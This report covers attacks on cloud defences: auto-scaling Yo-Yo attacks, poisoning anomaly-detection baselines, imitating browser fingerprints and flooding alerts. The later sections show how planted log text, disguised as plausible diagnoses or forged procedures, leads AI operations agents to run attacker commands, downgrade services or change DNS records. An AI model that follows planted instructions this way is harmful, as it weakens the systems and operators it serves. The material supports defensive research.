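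This is an inference from Google Cloud's documentation, not a tested attack. The attacker would also have to meet Cloud Armor's load and confidence conditions, which a real flood might well do. Anyone who can send such a flood can already slow the service down while the flood lasts. With the default settings, the attacker also gains a block that can outlast the flood by up to two hours.

### Turning auto-scaling against its owner

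The best-measured case in the cloud involves auto-scaling, which adds machines when a service is busy and removes them when demand falls. Auto-scaling doesn't block users itself, but operators also use it to defend against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with requests until legitimate users can't get through. In *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms*, Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides (2017) showed that an attacker can both slow the service and raise its owner's bill, with less traffic than a steady flood needs. They called this the Yo-Yo attack. The usual view had been that auto-scaling made denial-of-service attacks only a financial problem, because the service would keep running and its owner would pay for the extra machines.

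The attacker sends a burst of requests until the service has finished adding machines, then stops. The owner now has extra machines and no extra traffic. Once the service has removed the extra machines, the attacker sends the next burst, which again hits a service too small for it. The attacker times the bursts by sending a few probe requests and measuring how quickly the answers come back.

*DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism* (Cohen Gadol, 2016), a master's thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a medium-sized shop that receives 10,000 requests a minute on ten machines. An attacker adds 20,000 requests a minute. The service waits one minute before deciding to add 20 machines, which take two minutes to start. Removing them takes another three minutes in total, so one cycle lasts six minutes, and the attacker sends traffic for only the first three.

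For those three minutes, ten machines carry three times their normal load. The extra load is 200 per cent for half of each six-minute cycle, or 100 per cent on average. The owner pays for the 20 additional machines from the moment they begin to start, which is five minutes of each cycle, and so pays for an average of about 167 per cent more machines (200 × 5/6). A steady flood of the same strength would require twice as much traffic from the attacker and would slow the service only for the first few minutes.

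The thesis also covers a service that adds machines one at a time, and two variants of the attack. One uses short bursts to stop the service from ever removing its extra machines, and the other ends each burst just before the service would add machines.

| Attack | Attack traffic, compared with a steady flood | Extra machines | Extra load per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flood, machines added all at once | 100% | 200% | about 0% |
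| Yo-Yo, machines added all at once | 50% | about 167% | about 100% |
| Yo-Yo, machines added one at a time | 50% | about 100% | about 30% |
| Variant that maximises the bill | 50% | 200% | about 0% |
| Variant that maximises slowness | 80% | 0% | 160% |

The service that adapts faster suffers more from the Yo-Yo attack on both counts. Slow scaling isn't necessarily better overall, though, because adding 20 machines one at a time takes an hour in this example, and an ordinary flood would slow the service for most of that hour.

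These percentages come from the model. Cohen Gadol also ran the attack on Amazon's cloud against a small test server, with ten normal requests a second and 40 more during each burst. The number of machines rose and fell as the model predicted, response times followed a similar pattern, and the server kept returning errors for a while after the attack stopped. The test confirms that the mechanism works on a real cloud, but it is weaker evidence of how much damage the attack would do to a large service with its own filtering.

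It is unclear whether criminals use the attack. Administrators of cloud services told Cohen Gadol that some floods arrive in repeated waves, but the thesis has no information on whether attackers time those waves to auto-scaling. *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Ben David and Bremler-Barr, 2021) also says that attacks in bursts have been seen in recent years, and it applies the Yo-Yo attack to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Bremler-Barr and Czeizler (2023) extend the idea to services built from many small programs that scale separately.

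Cohen Gadol recommends filtering out the false requests, adding machines early and removing them slowly. The attacker then has to wait longer before each new burst can do harm, and legitimate users get faster service in between, but the owner pays for idle machines. Slow removal also helps an attacker who wants to raise the owner's bill, because fewer bursts are enough to keep the extra machines running.

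## Can attackers teach the system to treat an attack as normal?

An attacker who wants to steal data or flood a service usually needs the defence to do nothing. Baselines can make this possible because the software has to keep updating them from recent telemetry. Staff change jobs and companies release new products, so a baseline from last year would constantly raise false alarms. An attacker who can add to that telemetry can shift the baseline, a technique researchers call poisoning.

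### How far a baseline can move

Take a detector that watches one number, such as how much data an account downloads in an hour. It keeps a running mean m and raises an alert when a value exceeds m + τ, where τ (the Greek letter tau) is a fixed margin. Low values never raise an alert. When the detector accepts a value x, it moves the mean a fraction α of the way towards x:

new m = m + α(x − m).

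Rejected values don't change the mean, so a single enormous download has no effect on it. The attacker can raise the mean fastest by keeping each value exactly at the limit, m + τ, which the detector accepts. Each such value raises the mean by ατ and the limit by the same amount, so the next value can be slightly larger. Suppose α is 0.01 and τ is three standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean). Each value then raises the mean by 0.03 standard deviations, so raising it by 30 standard deviations takes 1,000 values, or about six weeks at one value an hour.

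This assumes that the attacker supplies every value. Now let the attacker supply only a share ν (the Greek letter nu), while the honest values stay at zero, where the mean began. An attacker's value raises the mean by ατ, and an honest one pulls it back by αm. The mean stops rising when the two effects balance:

ντ = (1 − ν)m, and therefore m = ντ / (1 − ν).

The fraction ν/(1 − ν) is the number of values the attacker supplies for each honest one. The formula no longer contains the learning rate α, so making the detector learn more slowly delays the attack but doesn't change its final effect.

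| Attacker's share of values | Where the mean settles | Largest value accepted, if τ is 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05τ | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 20% | 0.25τ | 3.75 standard deviations |
| 50% | τ | 6 standard deviations |
| 90% | 9τ | 30 standard deviations |

Once a thief has an account, a baseline kept for that account alone is therefore far more exposed than one pooled over many accounts. A thief who produces nine values for each one the owner produces reaches the bottom row of the table. In a pool of 1,000 equally active accounts, the same activity adds nine values to every 1,000 honest ones, and the mean settles at 0.009τ. If the owner goes on holiday, the thief supplies every value in the account's own baseline, and its mean has no upper limit.

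Pooling makes the detector less sensitive, though. A database administrator downloads far more than a receptionist, so a pooled detector needs a wide margin to avoid constant alerts, and a data theft may stay within that margin even if the attacker hasn't poisoned the baseline. An operator can run both kinds of baseline and respond to alerts from either, but will then get false alarms from both.

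A pool also protects less if one member can contribute more than its share. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* considers a model of which programs normally start which others, built from local models that many clients send in. A single client can report many rare program launches that have nothing to do with the planned attack. The launches in the attack then look less unusual by comparison. One defence is to detect and discard poisoned local models, but this may also exclude an honest client whose machines are unusual.

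An attacker needs to supply only a small share of a pool when the response depends on a low cut-off. Cloud Armor, for example, automatically deploys a rule only if it matches no more than 1 per cent of baseline traffic. Suppose an attacker plans a flood in which every request carries the same browser name. On a service that normally receives ten million requests an hour, the attacker could push that name above 1 per cent of the baseline by sending about 101,000 harmless requests an hour, or 28 a second. Cloud Armor would then not automatically deploy a rule blocking the name when the flood arrives. This is an inference from Google Cloud's documentation, and the software might still find another value that only the flood contains.

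### Tests on web requests

Real detectors usually weigh many features at once. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyses detectors that represent each web request as a point in a space with many dimensions. The detector averages the points it has learned from and rejects any new point farther than a fixed radius from this average.

If the attacker controls all new traffic, how far they can move the detector depends on how many past points it keeps. A detector that starts with n points and keeps every point moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii after i attack points, so moving it five radii takes at least 147n points. If it keeps only n points at a time, it can move i/n radii, so 5n points are enough. Keeping every point is much safer, but it also stops the detector from adjusting to legitimate changes in traffic, which is the reason for updating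 it.

When honest traffic is mixed in, the average moves by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii. This is the limit derived above, with the radius in place of τ. It holds only while the detector accepts honest requests. If the average moves far enough, some honest requests fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a cap on false positives. When the detector rejects more than a set share of honest traffic, it stops learning or returns to an earlier safe state. If the attacker controls 5 per cent of the traffic and the cap is 0.5 per cent, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

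They tested this on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, using 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. An attacker who controlled all the traffic could get an exploit accepted by replacing 2 to 35 per cent of the 250 requests in the detector's memory. For an attacker who controlled only part of the traffic, the formula predicted that the easiest exploit would require at least 5.5 per cent of it and the hardest at least 15.2 per cent. In simulations, the easiest failed at 4.5 per cent and succeeded at 6, and the hardest failed at 14 and succeeded at 16.

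Five per cent of the traffic is a lot of requests on a popular website, but only about 15 a day on an internal service that receives 300. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker can put the poisoned content in parts of a request that the server ignores, such as a header it doesn't expect. The shares are so low because all the exploits lay close to normal traffic, between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. An attack that looked very different would need a much larger share. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the trained model exactly, which is sensible for a security guarantee but makes the attack easier than it might be in practice.

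The cap on false positives works only if someone knows which rejected requests were legitimate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate with confidence, but this means the detector is always a little out of date. The cap also wouldn't protect the download detector, because the owner's ordinary small downloads stay under the limit as the thief raises it and so cause no false positives.

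### Slow poisoning of a network detector

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known test of gradual poisoning. The detector measures traffic volume on every link of a large network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and raises an alert when traffic doesn't fit them. Before flooding a victim along one route, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route in uneven amounts. The chaff adds variation on that route, which PCA learns as a normal pattern, and the later flood fits that pattern.

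Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one week of 2004 traffic from Abilene, an American backbone network, and simulated floods in the next week's traffic. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of the floods. In the most realistic version of the attack, the attacker could see the traffic on one incoming link and added chaff when that link was already busy. When this raised average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, the detector missed 28 per cent of floods. An attacker who could see the whole network and predict its future traffic did even better, but that attack is hardly practical. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that giving PCA more patterns did not help as a defence.

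The attacker had to add about 18 per cent to the traffic to make the detector miss half of all floods after a single week of poisoning. A slower version, which Rubinstein and colleagues named Boiling Frog, needs less added traffic, or chaff. The detector retrains each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it flagged as anomalous. Once it has trained on some chaff, it flags less of the next batch. When the attacker raised traffic by 5 per cent a week, the detector missed 50 per cent of floods after three weeks. At 15 per cent a week, it missed more than 70 per cent. On the slower schedules, the detector removed only about 5 per cent of the chaff.

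These multi-week figures come from synthetic traffic, because the real traffic changed too much for PCA to work consistently from week to week. The percentages are therefore unreliable for predicting what would happen on a real network, but the result shows that cleaning the data weekly isn't enough, even when legitimate traffic is unusually stable. Neither this experiment nor Kloft and Laskov's used cloud or identity data, so both are better evidence of how poisoning works than of how well a current cloud product would resist it.

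### Defences that limit the drift

The paper's defence, also called ANTIDOTE, uses robust statistics, methods that a minority of extreme values can't easily distort. For example, downloads of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gigabytes have a mean and a median of 3. If the last one becomes 500, the mean jumps to 102 and the median stays at 3. ANTIDOTE looks for patterns as PCA does, but measures variation with medians. Nelson (2010), a co-author of the paper, reports in the dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that 10 per cent chaff affected ANTIDOTE only slightly, and that it performed about as well as PCA when there was no poisoning.

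The main drawback of robust statistics is the computation they require, since there is generally no efficient way to find the exact answer and the software has to search for an approximate one. They also stop protecting the system once the attacker supplies half the data. They therefore suit a network or a large pool of users, but not a stolen account where the thief produces 90 per cent of the activity, because the median is then one of the thief's own values.

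For single accounts, an operator can limit how fast the baseline moves. If the mean may rise by no more than half a standard deviation a week, an attacker needs 60 weeks instead of six to raise it by 30 standard deviations. The baseline also adjusts just as slowly to legitimate changes. A team whose downloads really do grow by one standard deviation a week would move steadily further above its baseline and start setting off alerts after about six weeks.

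A patient attacker can stay below any weekly limit on changes to the baseline, so it helps to compare the current baseline with a frozen older copy. Many small steps then show up as one large difference. But the operator has to investigate every large difference, most of which will come from new jobs and projects, and approve a new frozen copy each time. The copy also has to be free of attacker activity, and one from 90 days ago may not be, because espionage intruders often go undetected for months.

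These measures take work that not every baseline justifies. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, offers a way to set priorities by estimating the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three common detection methods. It checks these estimates on standard test data. A baseline that controls access to customer records and can be corrupted with 20 samples should be protected before one that would take 20,000.

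### Copying the victim's normal behaviour

An attacker who can imitate the victim doesn't need to shift the baseline. At login, much of what the system knows about a visitor comes from a browser fingerprint, a combination of details such as browser version, screen size, fonts and time zone. *Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (Lin, Ilia and colleagues, 2022) explains that major services use fingerprints to help decide when to ask for extra proof of identity. But the visitor's own browser reports these details, and an attacker can make a browser report any values they choose.

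A phishing page, which imitates a real login page to collect passwords, can record the victim's browser fingerprint during the same visit. The attacker then signs in from a browser that reports the same values, preferably through a network address near the victim's home. Because the risk score is based on details that match the victim's usual sign-ins, the service may skip the second proof of identity. Lin and colleagues disclosed their findings to the vendors of the vulnerable services.

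Criminals were already selling this kind of imitation by 2020. In *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020), Campobasso and Allodi studied the largest market for it at the time, which had more than 260,000 stolen user profiles from around the world. Buyers didn't need to know how fingerprinting works, because the service automatically simulated the victim's environment on the buyer's machine. Phishing pages also use fingerprinting. In *Rods with Laser Beams* (2023), Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues found that the share of phishing pages using it doubled between the first and last months of their study. Some of those pages may have used it for purposes other than imitating victims, such as recognising and avoiding security companies' scanners.

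The obvious defence is to check for something the attacker can't copy. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which challenges tied to a user's device blocked more than 94 per cent of phishing-based attempts to take over accounts and all automated ones. However, a copied fingerprint lowers the risk score, so the service doesn't issue the challenge. Issuing it at every sign-in would solve this, but in a company of 2,000 people who each sign in twice a day, a ten-second challenge would take up about 11 hours of working time a day in total.

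Device-bound credentials avoid most of that burden. The device keeps a secret key in a security chip, and at each sign-in the service sends a random number for the chip to sign. The user doesn't have to type anything, and a stolen fingerprint doesn't contain the key. But older machines may lack a suitable chip, and people who lose their laptops still need a way to get back in, which attackers will try next. The key also doesn't protect against malicious software on the victim's own machine, which can use the chip without extracting the key.

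### Flooding the defence with alerts

An attacker can also make a detector so unreliable that its owner switches it off or tells it to ignore certain alerts. Kloft and Laskov mention this possibility but don't analyse it. The clearest measurements concern SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from its users' email. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, which the filter learns as spam. Legitimate messages that contain those words then look like spam to the filter. Rubinstein, in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, reports that when such attack messages made up 1 per cent of the training data, the filter's false-positive rate rose to 40 per cent.

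In Nelson's version of the test, 101 attack messages were enough to make a filter trained on 10,000 other messages unusable. Anyone who keeps losing legitimate email to a filter will probably turn it off, and then all the spam gets through. Nelson also reproduces real emails that resemble this attack, although nobody knows what their senders intended.

A security team is more likely to suppress one noisy rule than to switch off a whole detector. Suppose a rule produces 20 alerts a week, two of them real, and the team's software mutes any rule when fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts are real. An attacker who triggers just over 180 extra alerts a week, or about 26 a day, gets the rule muted, and nobody sees the two real ones. People also make this calculation informally. Tired analysts may dismiss a real alert by mistake, and a suppression rule repeats that mistake until somebody removes it.

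A narrow exception can be just as useful to an attacker. If the false alerts all seem to come from the backup service, an analyst may exclude that service's account from the rule. An attacker who has already taken over the account can then use it to steal data without triggering the rule, and so has good reason to cause false alerts first and wait for the exception.

Grouping repeated alerts is safer than silencing them, and the system should raise a new alert when anything about the pattern changes, such as the destination of the data. An attacker may still be able to hide one real event in a large group, so someone has to review samples from it. Exceptions should also expire. The team then has to decide again whether the returning alerts are harmless, which is tedious, but an exception that never expires can stay in place after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left.

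## Can text planted in logs steer an AI agent that repairs or defends a cloud?

An attacker who can get text into a log may need only a sentence or two to make a response agent treat a harmful change as the right repair, because the agent is a language model and reads the log's words as well as its numbers. A statistical baseline uses only the numbers, such as how many requests arrived or how much data an account downloaded, so an attacker has to spend weeks shifting it.

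### How an attacker's words get into a log

When programs log an error, they may include the input that caused it, which is often the best clue to what went wrong. For example, when someone requests a web page that doesn't exist, the server typically logs the address exactly as they wrote it. The security company LevelBlue describes how outsiders can trigger logged events, often without signing in, and how analysts' chatbots in security operations centres then feed those logs to a language model.

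Security logs are especially exposed because they record hostile input by design. A web firewall logs the requests it blocks, sometimes word for word, so an attacker's text can still reach an agent that reads the log. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes agents that followed instructions planted in such a record.

Labelled log fields, which prevent mistakes like the one in DenyHosts, give a language model much less protection. The model receives its instructions, the log and the labels as one stretch of text, so it may follow a sentence planted in a correctly labelled field. Strict formatting rules don't help, because the planted text doesn't break them.

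### From a failed request to a harmful repair

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents AIOpsDoom, a tool that automates the attack from outside. AIOps is short for AI for IT operations. The attacker has no privileged access and doesn't know which language model the agent uses or which parts of a request the target logs. The attack needs only a public interface and an agent that reads telemetry containing some of what the public sends.

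AIOpsDoom first scans the target's public addresses to identify the software behind them, and a crawler records the requests a browser sends while someone uses the site. The attacker then chooses a change that would weaken this system but look like ordinary maintenance, and prepares a short text recommending it.

In the next stage, telemetry injection, a fuzzer (a program that sends malformed input to provoke errors) puts the text into one part of a request at a time, such as a form field, a cookie or a header. It also requests nonexistent pages with the text in the address. Many of these requests fail, and well-designed applications log failures in detail. For every 100 requests, the fuzzer left an average of about 75 tainted records in a test social network, 22 in a hotel-booking system and between five and six in an online shop.

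The attacker also has to get the agent to read the planted text. Many agents start work when an alert fires, and in the main experiments an alert fired after more than 100 errors in 60 seconds. The fuzzer's failed requests can exceed such a limit, so the requests that plant the text can also start the agent. Other agents respond to support tickets, which an attacker may be able to submit, or run on a schedule, in which case the attacker waits for the next run.

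When the agent runs, it collects metrics, logs and traces, including the planted text. If it accepts the text, it proposes or makes the recommended change, and the attacker can then exploit the new weakness. Pasquini and colleagues tried three kinds of change: adding a software package source controlled by the attacker, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. Adding the package source is probably the most valuable to an attacker, who can then supply code for the target to install.

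In one run that the paper follows step by step, the agent checked several metrics before it opened the web server's log at the fifth step and found the planted text. It reported the attacker's explanation as the root cause and added the server's exact software version, which it had looked up itself. Accurate details like this could make a false report more convincing to anyone who has to approve the repair.

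### Why a false diagnosis works where an order fails

The planted text contains a plausible explanation of the errors and a repair that would make sense if the explanation were true. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In machine learning, reward hacking means that a system meets its stated objective by a shortcut its designers didn't intend, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut. The operator has asked the agent for a cause and a repair, so the agent can accept the planted ones without abandoning its task. An open command to drop the task and do something else is much easier to recognise as an attack, and developers train models to resist such commands.

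The attacker can also produce the symptoms that the planted text describes. If the text blames missing pages on an outdated web server, the fuzzer can first request hundreds of pages that don't exist. An agent that checks the telemetry will then find real errors, even though the text gives a false cause for them.

To compare the two approaches, Pasquini and colleagues took ten standard prompt injections from public sources and attached one of the same harmful repairs to each. They used the same tool to deliver them to the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, with the model's external safeguards switched off. None of the ten worked. The agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures in about 54 per cent of runs, and ignored it in about 43 per cent. In the rest, it used up its allowed steps without giving an answer.

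The comparison put open commands at a slight disadvantage. Several of the ten were written to get chatbots to break their safety rules, using cover stories about novels or role-playing games, and they looked badly out of place in a server log. The test shows that stock phrases fail. A command written for logs might do better, although later studies also found that disguise matters a great deal.

### How often AIOpsDoom succeeded

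Pasquini and colleagues ran their experiments on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates cloud operations, using its three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking system. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Flash also supervises its own workflow and draws on past failures. The three applications, two designs, two models and three kinds of harmful change made 36 combinations, each run five times, for a total of 180 trials.

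A trial counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted, as judged by another language model, o4-mini. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 per cent, but the real rate is probably much lower because the judging task was simple.

The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of trials. Success varied more with the model (96 per cent for GPT-4o and 84 for GPT-4.1) than with the agent's design (91 per cent for ReAct and 89 for Flash). Downgrading a service worked in 93 per cent of trials and the other two changes in 88, perhaps because a downgrade is a common repair for a real fault. Even the most resistant pairing, Flash with GPT-4.1, accepted the attacker's repair 82 per cent of the time. When that pairing ran on a schedule instead of in response to an alert, 11 of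 15 attacks succeeded.

The attack succeeded most often on the social network, in 97 per cent of trials, followed by the shop at 92 and the hotel system at 82. The hotel system recorded the attacker's text only in its traces, and only as part of a web address. Web addresses can't contain spaces or certain other characters, so software replaces them with codes. The planted sentences therefore reached the agent broken up by percent signs and digits, and it often ignored them. This formatting wasn't intended as a defence and gave only weak protection. The shop's rate was slightly lower than the social network's because the shop produces so much other telemetry that the agent sometimes never opened a tainted record. The paper's 82 per cent for the hotel system implies 11 failures in 60 trials, but its breakdown of failures lists 13, which would make the rate 78 per cent.

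The 90 per cent figure counts harmful repairs that agents chose, and a company may require approval before anyone carries them out. It therefore does not estimate how often an attacker would break into a real cloud. The test applications also had no real fault, so the agent had few other explanations to weigh against the attacker's. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. The result is still strong evidence that the method worked on agents of that generation, because it held for every application, agent and aim tested.

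### Eight models reading the same logs

AIOpsDoom's two models came from one company, so the results are weak evidence of how much models differ. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models from seven companies on 9 and 10 April 2026. The benchmark contains 42 texts, 32 with an attack and ten harmless, in five kinds of cloud data, including application logs, error reports and the output of software build systems. Shah placed the texts directly in AWS resources, so the benchmark tests only the last part of the attack, after the text has reached the log.

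Each model had tools for reading the data and running commands. Shah's software intercepted every command and classified it as dangerous or not, but executed none of them. Each model was given each attack text five times under each of three instructions, for 160 trials per instruction. The "active" instruction told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" one added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the "encouraged" one told it to execute fixes directly.

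The first three columns of figures in the table show results for attack texts under the active instruction. The fourth shows results under the passive instruction, and the last covers the harmless texts under the active instruction, with 50 trials per model.

| Model | Ran the attacker's command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Recognised an injection | Ran the attacker's command when told not to execute fixes | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
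|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% |

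The attack's success depends on the model and its instructions. Adding one sentence that told the models not to execute fixes nearly eliminated the attack for seven of the eight, but an agent that follows this instruction repairs nothing. Llama still ran the attacker's command in 30 per cent of trials, so operators can't treat the instruction as a substitute for removing the agent's tools.

Six of the attack texts were written to make the agent run the attacker's code, for instance by downloading a program. Under the active instruction, six models ran such code in at least some trials, and Gemini did so in 29 of 30. Neither Claude model did so under any instruction. Encouraging the agent to execute fixes raised GPT-4o's count from 22 of 30 trials to 28 but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19, and the paper doesn't explain why.

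Disguise made a large difference here too. In all five runs, GPT-4o resisted text that openly announced an override, but it also obeyed text in all five runs that presented the command as part of a standard procedure and cited an invented procedure number. Before running one of the attacker's commands, Devstral justified it by stating that the logs documented the resolution.

### Recognising an injection and still acting on it

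Recognising an attack does not reliably protect a model from it. In Shah's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised an injection 80 per cent of the time, far more often than any non-Claude model, yet it ran the attacker's exact command in 8.8 per cent of trials. Kimi recognised far fewer injections and ran the command at a similar rate, 11.9 per cent. Gemini once identified a text as suspicious, removed the web address that the command would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system.

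Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command verbatim, but in 19.4 per cent of trials it ran a different command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Shah attributes these commands to the planted text. The results on harmless logs support this explanation for Sonnet, which ran no dangerous commands on those logs, but not for Opus, which ran dangerous commands on 18 per cent of harmless logs and 15.6 per cent of malicious ones. Opus's overall rate is therefore not evidence that the attack influenced it, although the verbatim commands clearly came from the attacker.

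Llama ran dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials on harmless logs. Some of these logs listed the steps somebody had taken to resolve a past incident, and a model that treats every written command as an instruction may repeat them. This is a serious fault even when nobody is attacking the cloud. The exact percentages are less certain, because the software identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns that Shah hadn't validated, and some of the commands it counted may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

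The 160 trials per model also repeat only 32 texts, which makes them less informative. Shah's 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4o's verbatim rate, 44.5 to 60.4 per cent, assumes that the trials are independent. If each model always responded to the same text in the same way, as GPT-4o did with the two texts above, there would be only 32 independent results per model, and GPT-4o's interval would widen to about 35 to 70 per cent. The large gap between Llama and the Claude models would still be clear, but the order of the models in the middle might be due to chance.

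Shah worked alone, wrote the planted texts by hand and did not test production agents. The benchmark's tools accept any command, while production agents often have narrower ones, so Shah describes the results as an upper bound on the harm to agents with tighter limits. A real attacker could still achieve more against a given model than the results show, by repeatedly rewriting a text that fails.

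### Filters that check the log first

Several companies sell filters that scan a model's input for prompt injections. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one of Shah's 32 attack texts, and Google Cloud's Model Armor detected none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI also detected one, and flagged a harmless text. The filter in AWS's Bedrock doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return, so it never examined the logs.

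The filters did detect the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. According to Shah, this is because developers train filters mainly on direct attacks, and timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like routine operational writing. When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its vulnerability reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI safety filters.

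Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with a different set of injected texts. Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, a research method that trains a language model to find injections, caught 15 per cent. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean data.

Better training may improve these figures, but a filter that judges only wording cannot distinguish an engineer's genuine note recommending a downgrade from an identical note planted by an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, therefore removes text that outsiders could have written instead of judging whether it looks malicious.

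### When the text changes only the verdict

Many security teams use language models only to sort and summarise alerts. Planted text can't make such a model change a server, but it can cause a wrong verdict, such as a report that an attack was harmless. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-4o mini, a small model, on three tasks: labelling log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. Each condition used 200 synthetic entries, with text planted only in the 120 that recorded attacks, such as attempts to break into a database.

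Pandey and Bhujang compared four kinds of text. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, and text made to look encoded failed on every task. False claims of authority, supposedly from a security administrator, worked much better, as did forged structure, which imitated the end of a log followed by an official conclusion. The table gives the success rates of these last two kinds with no defence and with the one of the study's three defences that was strongest on average, which tags every field as untrusted data and restricts the model to a few fixed answers.

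| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, strongest defence | Forged structure, no defence | Forged structure, strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise the entry | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

Averaged over all four kinds of planted text, the attack success rate falls from 26.6 per cent without a defence to 11.8 per cent with the strongest one. That average includes two kinds that rarely or never worked, which an attacker would soon abandon. For the other two, shown in the table, the average falls from about 50 per cent to about 24 per cent.

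Adding defences sometimes made attacks more successful. Tagging the fields as untrusted cut the success rate of label attacks that claimed false authority from 68 to 15 per cent, but also restricting the model to a few fixed labels raised it to 33 per cent. Pandey and Bhujang think this restriction leads the model to choose "benign" more often because it defers to the supposed administrator.

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, and their failures are hard to spot automatically. When forged structure corrupted a summary with no defence in place, the summary usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It rarely called the attack benign outright, so monitoring software that looks only for that label would miss nearly all of these cases.

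Older evidence on prompt injection may be a poor guide to current models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from published results, and it predicted that direct orders would get 92 per cent of attacks labelled harmless, but the figure for the real model was zero. Results for current models could become outdated just as quickly, and the study covers only one model and no production logs.

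Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a test of five open-source models in which text planted in a network security log misled an AI summariser in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1 per cent. That figure is an average across nine conditions, so it doesn't show how high the rate was in the worst of them.

Real logging systems may shorten or reformat text before an agent sees it, which could ruin a planted message, as the hotel system's web addresses did. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, examines this in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026. The poster catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive in a real company's production log system and tests which of them reach and steer the agents built on it. The abstract describes suppressed alerts, investigations that follow a decoy, and agents that can't reach a conclusion, but gives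 no success rates.

### When the agent changes the system

If planted text misleads an agent that has authority over accounts or firewalls, the agent can do harm directly, without anyone relying on its wrong verdict. Nguyen calls this actuator hijacking and demonstrates it on a working security system in which a language model reads logs and changes firewall rules. Without defences, planted text caused harmful actions in three of eight scenarios. In one of them, the text induced a false positive, and the system blocked the network's own gateway, which connects it to other networks.

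None of the eight scenarios ended in a harmful action under Nguyen's full defence, which lets the agent act only on values from trusted fields. Eight scenarios on one system with one model prove that the attack is possible, but they can't measure how often it would succeed. Three successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate between about 9 and 76 per cent. Promptfoo describes a related failure by an agent in a simulated environment called OpenSec. The agent isolated machines or blocked domains named only in the planted text, without checking other evidence.

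The most detailed demonstrations on commercial products come from Tenet, an Israeli start-up that sells protection for AI agents. It presented a set of attacks it calls GhostJacking on 9 August 2026, also at DEF CON 34. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, one attack starts with a request that Cloudflare's web firewall blocks and logs. The request's user-agent header contains text that imitates a security scanner's finding. When someone later asks the coding agent Cursor to review the errors, it changes the organisation's DNS records to fix the supposed problem. The attacker can then receive traffic and email meant for the organisation.

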